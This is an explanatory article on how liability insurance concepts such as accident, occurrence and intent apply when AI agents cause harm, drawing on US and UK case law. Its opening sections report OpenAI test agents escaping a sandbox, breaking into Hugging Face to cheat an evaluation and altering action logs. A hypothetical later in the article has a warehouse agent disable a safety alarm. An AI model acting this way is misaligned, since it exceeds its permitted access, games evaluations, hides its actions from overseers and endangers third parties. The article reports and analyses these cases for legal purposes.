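# Whose intent counts when an AI agent causes harm: accident, occurrence and intent in insurance contracts

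## Liability insurance, AI agents and the question of intent

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays what a person or business owes others for injury or loss, usually along with the cost of defending the claim. Insurers sell it to cover accidents and generally refuse to pay for harm that the insured (the person or company whose liability or loss the policy covers) set out to cause. This distinction works tolerably well when only careless or malicious people could be to blame, but less well for AI agents, which are AI systems that receive a goal, plan their own steps and act through software or machines with little or no human approval. An agent can take a harmful step as a means to its goal even though nobody at the insured company wanted the harm. A well-documented case occurred in July 2026.

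### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes and had used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the test's solutions, and broke into its production systems to get them. OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

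Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier, without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. Its later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. In it, the company concluded that the whole intrusion was, "from the agent's point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

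*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two outside research groups found in the transcripts. About 1,200 agents traded messages on an improvised board, and 700 of them joined the attack, although much early commentary referred to a single agent. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from 26 August, most agents already had the correct flag by cheating but continued because they wrongly believed the scorer was checking how they had obtained it.

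Insurers will be most interested in what that account shows about choice. OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". But their chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a task, contains passages that would be damaging if an employee had written them in an email. One agent wrote that the agents were attacking a third party "potentially outside intended scope" and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Some other agents declined to take part, and one of them called the activity on the board "clearly unethical".

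OpenAI's staff had also made choices much earlier in the chain of events. They ran the test with reduced safeguards, and their chain-of-thought monitors did not cover it. One internal team had seen an agent gain internet access it was not allowed to have in late May. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His view does not rule out carelessness, which businesses buy liability insurance to cover.

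The event can be described in two ways. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* (2026), an English law firm's note for insurers, stresses that the agent did not malfunction and broke in because that was the most efficient route to its objective. OpenAI's later findings cast doubt on the efficiency, but the rest of the point stands. Judged by the agent's steps, the intrusion looks like a burglary. From the position of everyone at OpenAI, it looks more like a burst pipe, something that happened to the company through a system it had failed to contain. Whether an insurer must pay depends on which description the policy wording makes relevant. No insurance claim over the incident had become public when Rosanes, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (2026), reviewed how existing policies might apply, so the question has to be answered from the wording and from older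 cases about people.

### How a policy is put together

A policy begins with an insuring agreement, which states what the insurer promises to pay for. Definitions fix the meaning of the words in that promise, exclusions narrow it, and endorsements, which are amendments attached to a standard form, can add or remove coverage. The main US form for businesses is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy. As PropertyCasualty360's *CGL Coverage Form* (2005) explains, the policy's exclusions "shape the broad scope of the insuring agreement", so reading either part alone is misleading about what is covered.

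Under a commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the insurer pays for bodily injury and property damage caused by an "occurrence". A policy in the records of the City of Everett, Washington, uses the usual definition of an occurrence as an accident, including continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same harmful conditions. The standard form does not define "accident". A separate exclusion removes coverage for injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Intent can therefore matter both in deciding whether there was an accident and in applying the exclusion.

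The difference matters because it affects who bears the burden of proof. Under the California Supreme Court's *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998), the insured must first show that its claim falls within the basic scope of cover, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. The New York Appellate Division's *Consolidated Edison Company of New York, Inc. v. Allstate Insurance Company* (2001) required the insured to prove an "accident", given the policies in that case, and the New York Court of Appeals (2002) left that burden on the insured. The dispute concerned a gas plant that Consolidated Edison's predecessors had run from 1873 to 1933, and when evidence is that old, the burden of proof can decide the outcome.

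There may also be too little evidence to reconstruct why an AI agent acted as it did. That gap hurts the business that bought the policy if the dispute is about whether there was an accident, and the insurer if it is about the exclusion. This is a practical worry because Greenblatt reports that agents in the July incident altered some of the action logs they could reach, though not the original records behind the transcripts.

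Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, when policy wording can fairly be read two ways, courts read it against the party that drafted it, which is nearly always the insurer. US courts use the rule readily, though some relax it for large buyers who negotiated their own terms. English courts tend to treat it as a last resort and give it little weight between commercial parties of similar bargaining power. If a word has a settled meaning but is hard to apply to a new kind of event, such as harm caused by an AI agent, a court may see the difficulty as one about the facts and find no ambiguity for the rule to resolve.

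A CGL insurer's duty to defend requires it to pay for the insured's defence, and courts usually decide whether it applies from what the claimant alleges. Its duty to indemnify requires it to pay a judgment or settlement, and depends on the facts. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, an article by a law firm that acts for policyholders, points out that an allegation of negligent design or deployment of an AI system may trigger the duty to defend even while the parties still dispute indemnity. The insurer may therefore have to pay for the defence before anyone has established what the agent was doing or why.

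### Fortuity and moral hazard

The wording reflects an older principle, fortuity, which requires that the loss be a matter of chance from the insured's side. The principle often applies even when no clause states it. A New York decision reproduced by the law firm Weg & Myers applied it to an all-risk property policy, which covers every cause of loss except those it excludes. The insured had to show a fortuitous event, meaning one that happens by chance or accident, that was beyond its control. In the English case *British and Foreign Marine Insurance v. Gaunt* (1921), Lord Sumner explained that such a policy covers a risk, not a certainty, and does not cover a loss that the insured causes by its own act.

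Lord Sumner also thought that proving fortuity was "easily done". *Fortuity the Unnamed Exclusion* (2025) argues that later decisions support his view, because courts accepted the doctrine in name but found reasons to rule for the insured. An insurer resisting a claim over an AI agent would probably do better to rely on specific policy wording than on the general principle.

The main reason for the principle is moral hazard. When someone else will pay for a loss, the policyholder has less reason to prevent it and, in extreme cases, a reason to cause it, as when an owner burns down a failing shop. An insurer also cannot sensibly price an event that the policyholder can cause at will.

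This reasoning applies only partly to an AI agent. The agent collects no payout and pays no premium, so refusing cover doesn't change its incentives. Moral hazard can still arise among the people around it, because a company whose insurer pays for its agents' misconduct has less reason to spend money on monitoring them. But insurers normally manage this kind of carelessness through price, conditions and a retention (the part of each loss that the insured bears), while still selling the cover. The problem is harder when a business sets an agent a target it can meet only by breaking rules, then deliberately avoids checking how the agent meets it. Much of the reason for refusing to insure intended harm applies in that case, because people made the choice.

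### The lines of insurance

Businesses insure these risks under several policies. A CGL policy covers liability for bodily injury and property damage to others. An errors and omissions (E&O) policy covers clients' financial losses from faulty professional or technology services. A cyber policy covers the insured's own costs after a security breach or system failure, and often its liability to people whose data or systems were harmed. A crime policy covers money and other property that the insured loses to theft or fraud by employees or outsiders. A property policy covers damage to the insured's own buildings, equipment and stock, and often the income lost while they are out of use.

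An AI agent can cause any of these losses, sometimes several at once, and the boundaries between policies leave gaps. Saxe Doernberger & Vita note that technology E&O policies generally exclude bodily injury and property damage, so a business's CGL and E&O insurers may each say the other should cover the loss. Thomas Bentz, an insurance lawyer at Holland & Knight, described the same confusion between CGL and cyber cover for bodily injury in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Coverage under many cyber policies also depends on what an attacker did or meant to do. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) leaves open whether insurers will treat an intrusion by a model as a traditional cyber event.

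### Who answers for an agent

A liability policy pays only if the insured is liable, so the first step is to identify a person or company that the law holds responsible. An AI agent cannot be that party. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", incapable of being a principal or an agent in the legal sense. An AI agent is not ordinarily an insured either, because the standard CGL form gives that status to the business, its executives and its employees while they do its work, and does not list software. Responsibility therefore falls on the developer, which makes the model or agent, or on the deployer, the business that uses it. Clyde & Co expect the same after the July incident.

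Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, work through the legal routes by which a claimant might get there:

- **Negligence.** The claimant must prove that the developer or deployer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts are unlikely to hold that using an agent at all was unreasonable, so the claimant needs a specific missing precaution, and that is hard to identify while the prevention of misaligned behaviour remains an unsolved technical problem.
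- **Product liability.** A commercial seller answers for a defective product. The claimant need not show who was careless, but a developer that supplies its agent as a service may escape this route, and courts judge design defects by a standard close to reasonableness anyway.
- **Responsibility for the agent's acts.** An employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. As of late 2024 no US court had extended this to an AI agent. There is a logical obstacle too, since the employer's liability depends on the employee's, and software owes nobody a legal duty.

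If courts did take the third route, Weil and colleagues suggest that an agent's deliberate steps would probably fall within the scope of its job if it pursued its principal's goal by means the principal would reject, but probably not if it took up a substantially different goal. The July incident is hard to classify under this test because the agents began by cheating at their assigned task and some ended up gathering credentials for the group.

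They also discuss strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which requires no proof of fault, but doubt that most courts would apply it to AI agents unless a major event pushed them to. In an interview in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor who also advises an insurer, favours strict liability and compares an agent to a tiger whose owner pays whenever it bites. Lior concedes that this view is unpopular. Douglas also reports a July 2026 study of 559 US federal court opinions, which found that judges were mostly applying existing doctrines to AI.

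In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot's statement. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the idea, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling binds no other court, and the damages were only about C$650. The chatbot also made a plain error, with no sign that it was working around an obstacle.

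### A warehouse, an alarm and two claims

A more ordinary example shows the insurance problem more clearly than a hacking test. A company that stores frozen and chilled food for customers deploys an AI agent to run its refrigeration plant and instructs it to cut energy costs. The agent raises temperatures slightly at night, when electricity is expensive. Each time, an alarm system overrides the agent's settings and runs the compressors at full power. The agent records in its log that the alarm caused the lost savings, then switches the alarm off. No one had given it any instructions about the alarm.

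Over the following weekend the plant develops a fault. The alarm is off, so the staff get no warning. The cold rooms warm up and the customers' stock spoils. Refrigerant leaks into a corridor and injures a visitor. The customers and the visitor sue the warehouse, alleging that it gave the agent too much control and too little supervision.

Parts of the dispute have nothing to do with intent. Standard CGL forms exclude damage to goods in the insured's care, custody or control, so the claim for the stock would normally fall under warehouse legal liability insurance, a separate cover that storage businesses buy for their customers' goods. The visitor's injury falls under the CGL policy, but PropertyCasualty360 (2013) describes the CGL form's pollution exclusion as "nearly absolute", and an insurer might well invoke it for leaking refrigerant. The warehouse is assumed here to have bought both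 warehouse legal liability insurance and an endorsement that restores cover for refrigerant leaks.

That leaves the disabled alarm. In the July incident, the break-in was both the means the agents chose and the injury to Hugging Face. In the warehouse, the means and the harm were separate. The agent disabled the alarm on purpose, but neither the spoiled food nor the visitor's injury helped lower the energy bill. The warehouse's managers did not choose to disable the alarm or cause the harm that followed, but they did choose the agent, its instruction and the controls it could reach.

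## When harm from a deliberate decision counts as an accident

The warehouse's managers deliberately put the agent in charge of the refrigeration plant but did not mean to hurt anyone. Whether the visitor's injury was an "accident" under the CGL policy depends on which of those facts matters more, and US courts have disagreed on that question.

In California courts, a deliberate act is not an accident, even if the insured never wanted the harm, unless some further unforeseen event produced the damage. Other courts accept that a deliberate act can be an accident so long as "the resulting injury is unintentional". Kentucky and South Carolina are among the states that follow this rule, according to the Ninth Circuit's *AIU Insurance Company v. McKesson Corporation* (2024), a federal appeal decision that applied California law.

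Suppose a man throws a friend into a swimming pool as a joke and the friend hits a concrete step. A court that looks at the result would call this an accident, because the man intended only a splash. A California appeal court reached that conclusion in a similar case in 2008. But a year later the California Supreme Court decided *Delgado*, which later rulings read as tying the word "accident" to the insured's own injury-producing acts. On that reading, the injury is not an accident, because the man threw his friend deliberately, even though he didn't mean to hurt him.

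The California rule is less clear-cut than this suggests. The state's standard definition of an accident, which its Supreme Court repeated in 2018, includes an unexpected, unforeseen or undesigned "happening or consequence". Policyholders can fairly argue that the word "consequence" would be unnecessary if only the act counted. Courts have mostly ruled against them, and the most prominent recent example concerns software.

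### The claims against Meta

In *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC*, decided on 27 February 2026, the Delaware Superior Court considered whether insurers must pay to defend Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children. Individuals filed about 3,400 complaints, alleging addiction, depression and self-harm. School districts and local governments filed about 1,700, and 43 states have also sued. The public bodies want to recover what they spent responding to a youth mental health crisis. The plaintiffs generally allege that Meta designed its platforms to maximise engagement by exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, and aimed those designs at minors.

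Companies in the Hartford and Chubb insurance groups asked the court to declare that they had no duty to defend Meta. They sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, but both sides agreed that California law governed the meaning of "accident". To win, the insurers had to show that the complaints could not, on any conceivable theory, raise a single issue that the policies covered.

Judge Sheldon Rennie first asked whether the plaintiffs alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct. He found that they did not, so he asked whether they alleged some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that might have produced the damage. He found that they had not alleged this either, so the insurers won.

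On the first step, Meta relied on the negligence claims in the complaints and on allegations that it "should have known" its designs could cause harm. Rennie considered the facts alleged rather than their legal labels. To get a defence, Meta needed an allegation of something truly inadvertent, and the opinion gives the examples of a misprint in an advertisement and the slip of a chainsaw. The chainsaw example comes from two California cases about landowners who had trees cut in the mistaken belief that they owned the land. Both courts held that the mistake was irrelevant because the cutting itself went as planned. Rennie treated the claims that Meta failed to warn users in the same way, as complaints about misrepresentation tied to its deliberate running of the platforms.

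Rennie also considered Meta's motive, even though California courts say that the insured's subjective intent is irrelevant at this step. Rennie acknowledged an "inherent tension" in a footnote and tried to resolve it by separating purpose from intent. Purpose is the insured's "undeniable, high-level motive", such as selling guns, selling drugs or cutting trees. Intent is closer to the details of how the insured pursued that purpose. A court identifies the purpose and then compares the allegedly careless conduct with it to see whether anything went wrong by mistake. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's purpose was to maximise engagement, and nobody alleged that Meta made a mistake in pursuing it.

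On the second step, Rennie considered whether the injuries were within the range of foreseeable outcomes. In two of the precedents, the harm did not count as an accident. In one, a man deliberately kicked another in the groin and then argued that the injury was unforeseeable. In the other, a contractor knew of the risk of moisture from the floor below but underestimated it and laid carpet tiles anyway. Meta also argued that harmful posts by its users were the unforeseen happening, since it had not written them. Rennie replied that the alleged design was meant to get people to create and consume such content.

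### The opioid cases

Rennie took much of this reasoning from lawsuits over opioid painkillers. Two California counties and the City of Chicago had sued a group of drug manufacturers. They alleged that the companies knew opioids were unsuited to treating long-term pain but used a deceptive marketing campaign to get doctors to prescribe them for it. In *The Traveler's Property Casualty Company of America v. Actavis, Inc* (2017), the California Court of Appeal held that Travelers had no duty to defend the companies. On the facts alleged, their conduct was deliberate, and the injuries, including a resurgence in heroin use, were neither unexpected nor unforeseen. The companies also lost on a separate ground, because their policies excluded injuries arising from their own products.

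McKesson, the insured in the 2024 case, distributed the drugs but did not make them. The plaintiffs alleged that it flooded the market and ignored safeguards. McKesson argued that the unforeseen happening was the choices of others, since doctors prescribed the drugs, pharmacists dispensed them and users misused them. The Ninth Circuit rejected this and called the injuries the "functionally inevitable and entirely foreseeable" results of what McKesson allegedly did. The court also said that the phrase "knew or should have known" does not amount to an allegation that the company acted inadvertently. It explained that plaintiffs use the phrase because they must prove a foreseeable risk to win a negligence claim.

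The Ninth Circuit's decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, although *Actavis* is a published opinion. Simpson Thacher's *California court rules that insurers have no duty to defend opioid suits* (2024), a law firm's note, reports another ruling against McKesson later that year on the same ground. United Policyholders (2024) objected in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that all other courts had found an accident in opioid claims against distributors, and that the decision departed from California's own cases on deliberate acts with unintended consequences. The group is not neutral, but the Ninth Circuit itself accepted that courts applying Kentucky and South Carolina law had ordered insurers to defend similar opioid suits.

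In both opioid cases and in Meta's, the plaintiffs alleged that the harm grew as the business plan succeeded. They said that addiction rose with opioid sales, and that compulsive use by children rose with engagement. A claim over an AI agent may or may not have this feature, and the difference matters below.

### A ruling on allegations

Rennie decided only the duty to defend. The insurers did not seek judgment on the duty to indemnify, and Rennie wrote that Meta's actual intent "remains fully unresolved". Meta had complained that the coverage case would put it in a "two-front war", in which its own insurers would help the plaintiffs by arguing that it acted intentionally. Rennie thought this risk small and refused to pause the case, because the ruling rested on the plaintiffs' allegations and made no findings of fact.

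A California jury then found Meta negligent in one of the underlying cases, after a trial that ended on 25 March 2026, and Meta asked Rennie to reconsider. Rennie declined in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), dated 13 May, reasoning that a company can be liable for negligence under California law without having had an "accident". The trial testimony could not help Meta either, because facts outside the complaint count only if the insurer knew of them, or could have known, when the insured asked for a defence.

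That last rule could disadvantage a business whose AI agent causes harm. In the July incident, the detailed accounts of the agents' reasoning came well after the first disclosure. In that early period, a claimant's lawyer who knew little about what the agent did might draft a complaint blaming everything on a reckless corporate decision. If the insurer refused a defence based on that complaint, a later study of the transcripts might come too late to reverse the refusal.

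The 13 May order also entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal. It left undecided Chubb's claim to recover defence costs it had already paid, which will matter only if Meta loses. Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the ruling on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). No decision had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

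Until that court rules, the opinion is one trial judge's reading of another state's law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance coverage for emerging AI and social media liabilities* notes this limit and links the case to the spread of AI agents. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call the opinion "potentially troubling" for policyholders. A California court may soon give its own view. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reported on 1 October 2026 that Google had won the right to litigate its dispute over cover for similar social media claims in California instead of Delaware. According to Recamara (2026), in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it*, 30 states were seeking more than $1 trillion in damages from Meta at an August trial, on the same theory of deliberate design.

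### Deployment as the deliberate act

An insurer facing a claim over an AI agent could adapt Rennie's reasoning as follows:

1. The insured deliberately chose to deploy the agent, and chose its goal and its access.
2. The agent pursued the goal that the insured gave it.
3. Harm of this kind was foreseeable.
4. The harm therefore followed from deliberate conduct, with nothing unforeseen in between, and there was no accident.

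Each of the first three steps is open to challenge.

**The choice to deploy.** Almost every loss that a business insures against begins with a deliberate decision, such as a haulier's decision to send out a lorry or a builder's decision to dig. If a deliberate decision were enough to rule out an accident, a CGL policy would cover very little. The narrower California formula that Rennie quotes rules out an accident when the insured meant to do every act that led to the injury. The warehouse's managers intended the deployment and the instruction to save energy. They did not intend anyone or anything to switch off the alarm, which was one of the acts that led to the injury.

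The insurer can reasonably answer that nobody at Meta picked the individual posts its algorithms showed to children, and Rennie still attributed the results to Meta's deliberate design. But according to the plaintiffs, Meta had built the algorithms to deliver absorbing posts to children, whereas no one built the refrigeration agent to disable alarms or told it to. In the tree cases, the landowners lost because the cutting they had arranged went ahead as arranged. A landowner would have had a much better argument if the contractor had gone onto a third plot and felled an oak that nobody had mentioned.

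The step about the agent's goal may be factually wrong. Many of the agents in the July incident were trying to trick the test's scorer, which was not the goal OpenAI had in mind.

The warehouse agent, on the other hand, was trying to cut the energy bill. If a court describes the purpose as broadly as Rennie's footnote does, nearly every business accident has a purpose behind it. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning, for example, was trying to sell meals. In the opioid and Meta cases, the allegation that the harm grew with the plan's success connected purpose to harm. But the lower energy bill did not injure the visitor, and the agent could have saved a good deal of electricity with the alarm still on.

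Some deployments look much worse for the insured. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a companion app's users talking for as long as possible, and a vulnerable user is harmed by overuse. The complaint against Meta is nearly the same, except that it concerns a recommendation algorithm instead of an agent.

The most serious objection is to the rule that foreseeable harm from a deliberate act is never an accident. A claimant in a negligence case has to prove that the harm was foreseeable, so under this rule, proving the case against the insured would also prove that the insurer need not pay. Yet the California Supreme Court has said that a policy covering "accidents" promises cover for liability arising from the insured's negligent acts.

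Insurers reply that "negligent" and "accidental" mean different things, and that slips are still covered. The result is odd, because a warehouse would be covered if a technician mistyped a temperature, but not if the technician thought about it and carelessly chose a setting that was too warm. A lot of serious business negligence is of the second kind, a considered decision that turns out to be bad.

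One way to avoid this result is to take the Ninth Circuit at its word. The injuries in its case were "functionally inevitable" as well as foreseeable. An agent that runs a plant without trouble for months and then disables an alarm does not fit that description. But the carpet case is a problem for this reading, because that contractor had merely underestimated a known risk. A deployer that has read about agents getting around controls, and has judged the danger to be small, is in a similar position. (Courts draw finer distinctions between degrees of foresight when they apply the expected or intended exclusion.)

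The outcome also depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the harm. It is easy to foresee that an AI agent might exceed its instructions in some way, but much harder to foresee that an instruction about electricity would lead to refrigerant injuring a visitor in a corridor. Insurers will prefer the broad description, which becomes easier to defend with each widely reported incident like the one in July.

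### The agent's choice as the unforeseen happening

Even if a court accepts that deployment was the relevant act and was deliberate, the deployer can still argue for coverage under California law. It can argue that the agent's own decision to disable the alarm was the "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening".

The decision was plainly additional because it was a new step that nobody at the warehouse took. Whether it was unexpected and unforeseen depends on what people knew. If a manager had read the agent's log entry about the alarm and done nothing, the argument would be much weaker. OpenAI would have a similar difficulty because one of its teams saw a warning sign in May.

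"Independent" is the hardest requirement to meet. In the opioid cases, the free choices of doctors, pharmacists and drug users were not independent enough. Rennie also relied on a 2025 federal decision about SureFire, a maker of gun accessories, in which even a mass shooter's conduct was not independent enough, because the plaintiffs alleged that the shooting depended on the company's advertising. That decision was under appeal when Rennie wrote. If a gunman's decision to kill can fail this test, a court will be reluctant to treat software that the insured installed and instructed as independent.

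The best authority for the deployer is *Ledesma*, a 2018 decision of the California Supreme Court. An employee had sexually assaulted a minor, and the court held that the employer's alleged negligence in hiring him could be an accident, because the assault was unforeseen from the employer's side. The Ninth Circuit read *Ledesma* as limited to negligent hiring, retention and supervision. McKesson could not rely on the case because of that limit, but the warehouse might be able to, since the customers and the visitor allege too little supervision and their claims about the agent resemble claims about a badly chosen employee. A court would still have to extend the rule from people to software, which cannot commit a wrong of its own.

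The warehouse agent also differs from the employee in *Ledesma* because it was trying to meet the target it had been given, while he was not doing his employer's work when he committed the assault. An agent that took up an unrelated goal would look more independent, so the deployer may have a better claim to cover in that case than when its agent pursues its instructions too aggressively.

This fits badly with liability law. If courts came to treat agents like employees, along the lines Weil and colleagues suggested, the deployer would be most exposed to liability when the agent stuck to its assigned goal, which is also when it is hardest to call the agent's choice independent.

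The warehouse could argue more simply that the unforeseen event was the fault in the refrigeration plant. Nothing suggests that the agent caused the fault, which happened after the alarm was switched off and started the damage. Most people would call a machine breaking down over a weekend an accident. The insurer will correctly say that refrigeration plants have alarms because they break down, but knowing that a plant may fail one day is different from finding that its failure was "functionally inevitable". If a court accepts the warehouse's argument, it need not rule on the agent's choice. OpenAI could not make a similar argument about the July intrusion, because no separate breakdown came between the agents' decisions and the harm to Hugging Face.

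### The warehouse and the developer under each test

In a state whose courts look at the result, the visitor's claim under the CGL policy arises from an accident, because the warehouse's managers did not intend the injury. The insurer must then rely on the expected or intended exclusion and prove that it applies. The managers did not intend the loss of the stock either, but that claim falls under the warehouse legal liability policy, so the test matters there only if that policy also makes cover depend on an accident.

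In California, the wording of the complaint matters a great deal. "Too much control and too little supervision" sounds like a description of decisions, and an insurer would argue that it alleges nothing inadvertent. But suppose the visitor's lawyer adds that a technician meant to lock the alarm settings and forgot. That is inadvertent, like the slip of the chainsaw, and it could require the insurer to defend the whole action, because a California insurer that must defend one claim must generally defend them all. Claimants often have a reason to add such an allegation, since they want an insurer to pay them. Even without it, the warehouse should do better than Meta did, because the plant had a fault and nobody has suggested that saving energy was itself harmful.

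The developer that built the agent is more exposed than the warehouse. Suppose the visitor also sues the developer, alleging that it trained the agent to persist in the face of obstacles and released it without anything to stop it from disabling safety equipment. Like the claims against Meta, this claim is about design. The developer deliberately trained and released the agent to sell a product that finishes its tasks. Customers pay partly for that persistence, so the visitor can allege that the harm came from the design working as intended, which would be harder to allege against the warehouse. If the developer's own tests had shown agents bypassing controls, the visitor would cite them to show that the danger was foreseeable, and the insurer would then cite the visitor's allegations to argue that the harm was not an accident.

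The developer's best reply is that nobody designed the agent to disable alarms, and that the tendency came out of training and was, from the developer's side, a defect. Meta cited *Geddes & Smith*, a 1959 California Supreme Court decision, for the idea that a product defect can be unforeseen even though the company distributed the product on purpose. Rennie's opinion lists the case among Meta's authorities without discussing it, so its standing after *Delgado* is unclear. The reply would work well if the cause was a coding error in a feature that should have blocked access to the alarm, which is much like a misprint, but badly if the developer had seen the tendency in testing, thought it rare and shipped the agent anyway, as the carpet contractor did with the damp floor.

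In Kentucky or South Carolina, the developer could much more easily show that the visitor's injury was an accident, because it did not intend the injury. It could still lose its cover if its CGL policy excludes injuries arising from its own products, which is the separate ground on which the drug companies lost in *Actavis*.

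## Whose state of mind the policy looks to

According to the Texas Supreme Court's *King v. Dallas Fire Insurance Co* (2002), insurers added the words "from the standpoint of the insured" to the CGL form in 1966 to end confusion over whether to judge an accident from the insured's side or the victim's. Almost every injury is an accident to the person who suffers it, so judging from the victim's side would have led to cover nearly every time. The phrase first appeared in the definition of "occurrence", and in 1986 insurers moved it into what is now the expected or intended exclusion.

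The phrase also matters when someone other than the person who did the harm claims on the policy. If a worker hits someone and the employer claims, a court could judge the event from the position of the victim, the worker or the employer, and the wording points to the employer's. A second standard clause, called separation of insureds, supports the same reading. It says the insurance applies as if each named insured were the only one, and separately to each insured who faces a claim. Employees are usually insureds too, so the policy works rather like a separate policy for each of them and for the employer. A worker who throws a punch may lose his own cover, but that does not decide whether the employer keeps its cover.

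This wording seems to favor a business whose AI agent causes harm. The agent is not an insured, so its aims matter no more than a stranger's, and the test is what the people at the warehouse expected or intended. But some policies are worded differently, and it isn't always obvious which people's state of mind counts as the warehouse's. The nearest precedents concern employers who made insurance claims after a worker hurt someone.

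### Employers who claimed for what their workers did

Carlyle King ran a small Texas business that cleared leftover materials from building sites. A man from another company confronted one of King's workers, Carlos Lopez, about missing and damaged wiring, and Lopez kicked him in the face. The injured man sued King both as the employer responsible for Lopez's actions and for King's own negligence. He alleged that King had not checked whether Lopez had a criminal record and had not trained him to handle disputes on site peacefully. King's insurer, Dallas Fire, refused to defend him because the kick was intentional.

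The Texas Supreme Court held that the complaint alleged an "occurrence", so the insurer had to defend. It relied on the separation clause and on the structure of the policy. If an injury that anyone intended could never be an occurrence, the exclusion for injury intended by the insured would be redundant, and insurers would not need the separate assault exclusions they often add to CGL policies. Travelers, an insurer that filed a brief supporting Dallas Fire, argued that the separation clause was only an aid to interpreting exclusions. The court replied that the drafters had expressly exempted the policy limits from the clause and could have exempted the insuring agreement too.

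Some courts had ruled differently. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a region that includes Texas, had reasoned that a claim for negligent hiring would not exist without the worker's intentional act, so the claim should be excluded from coverage if the act was. The Texas court thought this wrongly attributed the worker's intent to the employer. It listed New York and Ohio among the states that shared its view and West Virginia among those that did not.

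California joined the first group in 2018 with its Supreme Court's decision in *Liberty Surplus Ins. Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co., Inc*. A 13-year-old student had accused an employee, an assistant superintendent on a building project at a middle school, of sexual abuse. A federal trial judge had ruled for the insurer, reasoning that the employee's hiring and supervision had merely set events in motion and were too remote from the abuse.

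The California Supreme Court disagreed. Negligence law already accepts that careless hiring can be a "substantial factor" in an assault, and the court applied the same causation test to the insurance. As the student alleged it, the occurrence began with the employer's negligence and ended with the employee's act. Even if the hiring was deliberate, the abuse could be the independent event that California's test for an accident requires.

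Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but thought the majority had not clearly separated the accident from the conduct that led to it. In his view, the employer hired and supervised the man deliberately, and the accident was the abuse, seen from the employer's position. A deployer should prefer this reading, because it could admit choosing the agent deliberately and still say that what the agent did was an accident. But Liu wrote only for himself, and the majority kept tying "accident" to the insured's own conduct, a formula that later worked against Meta.

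*Ledesma* also gives some support to a developer's argument that an unforeseen defect in its agent can be an accident. *Geddes & Smith*, the product-defect case that Meta cited, concerned aluminium doors that failed unexpectedly after installation. In 2018 the Supreme Court of California still treated that case as the source of its definition of an accident, although it had abandoned the case's use of the injured person's viewpoint.

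In both American cases, the claimant alleged that the employer itself was negligent. The Texas court expressly left open whether an insurer must defend an employer that is liable only for the worker's wrongful act.

The UK Supreme Court's *Burnett or Grant v International Insurance Co of Hanover Ltd* (2021) concerned that kind of liability. Jonas Marcius, a door steward at a bar in Aberdeen, held a customer, Craig Grant, in a neck hold for up to three minutes, and Grant died. Marcius had ignored his training, in which the instructors considered such a hold too dangerous even to demonstrate in a classroom. A jury acquitted him of murder and convicted him of assault, and the sentencing judge accepted that his actions were "badly executed, not badly motivated". Marcius's employer, a security firm, had gone into liquidation, so Grant's widow claimed directly against its insurer.

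The policy covered liability for "accidental" injury, and the court judged that word from the employer's perspective. The court followed an earlier Court of Appeal case about a nightclub doorman who had punched a man. But the judges in that case had warned that if the security company's board had adopted a deliberately aggressive policy towards troublesome customers, a resulting injury very probably could not count as fortuitous from the company's perspective.

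The exclusion was harder for the widow to overcome. It removed cover for liability arising from "deliberate acts" of the insured or of any director, partner or employee, so the doorman's own state of mind mattered. The insurer accepted that intending the neck hold was not enough to make the act "deliberate", since many careless acts are intended in that sense, but argued that the word covered both an intention to injure and recklessness about injury. The widow argued that it covered only an intention to kill, or at least to injure seriously.

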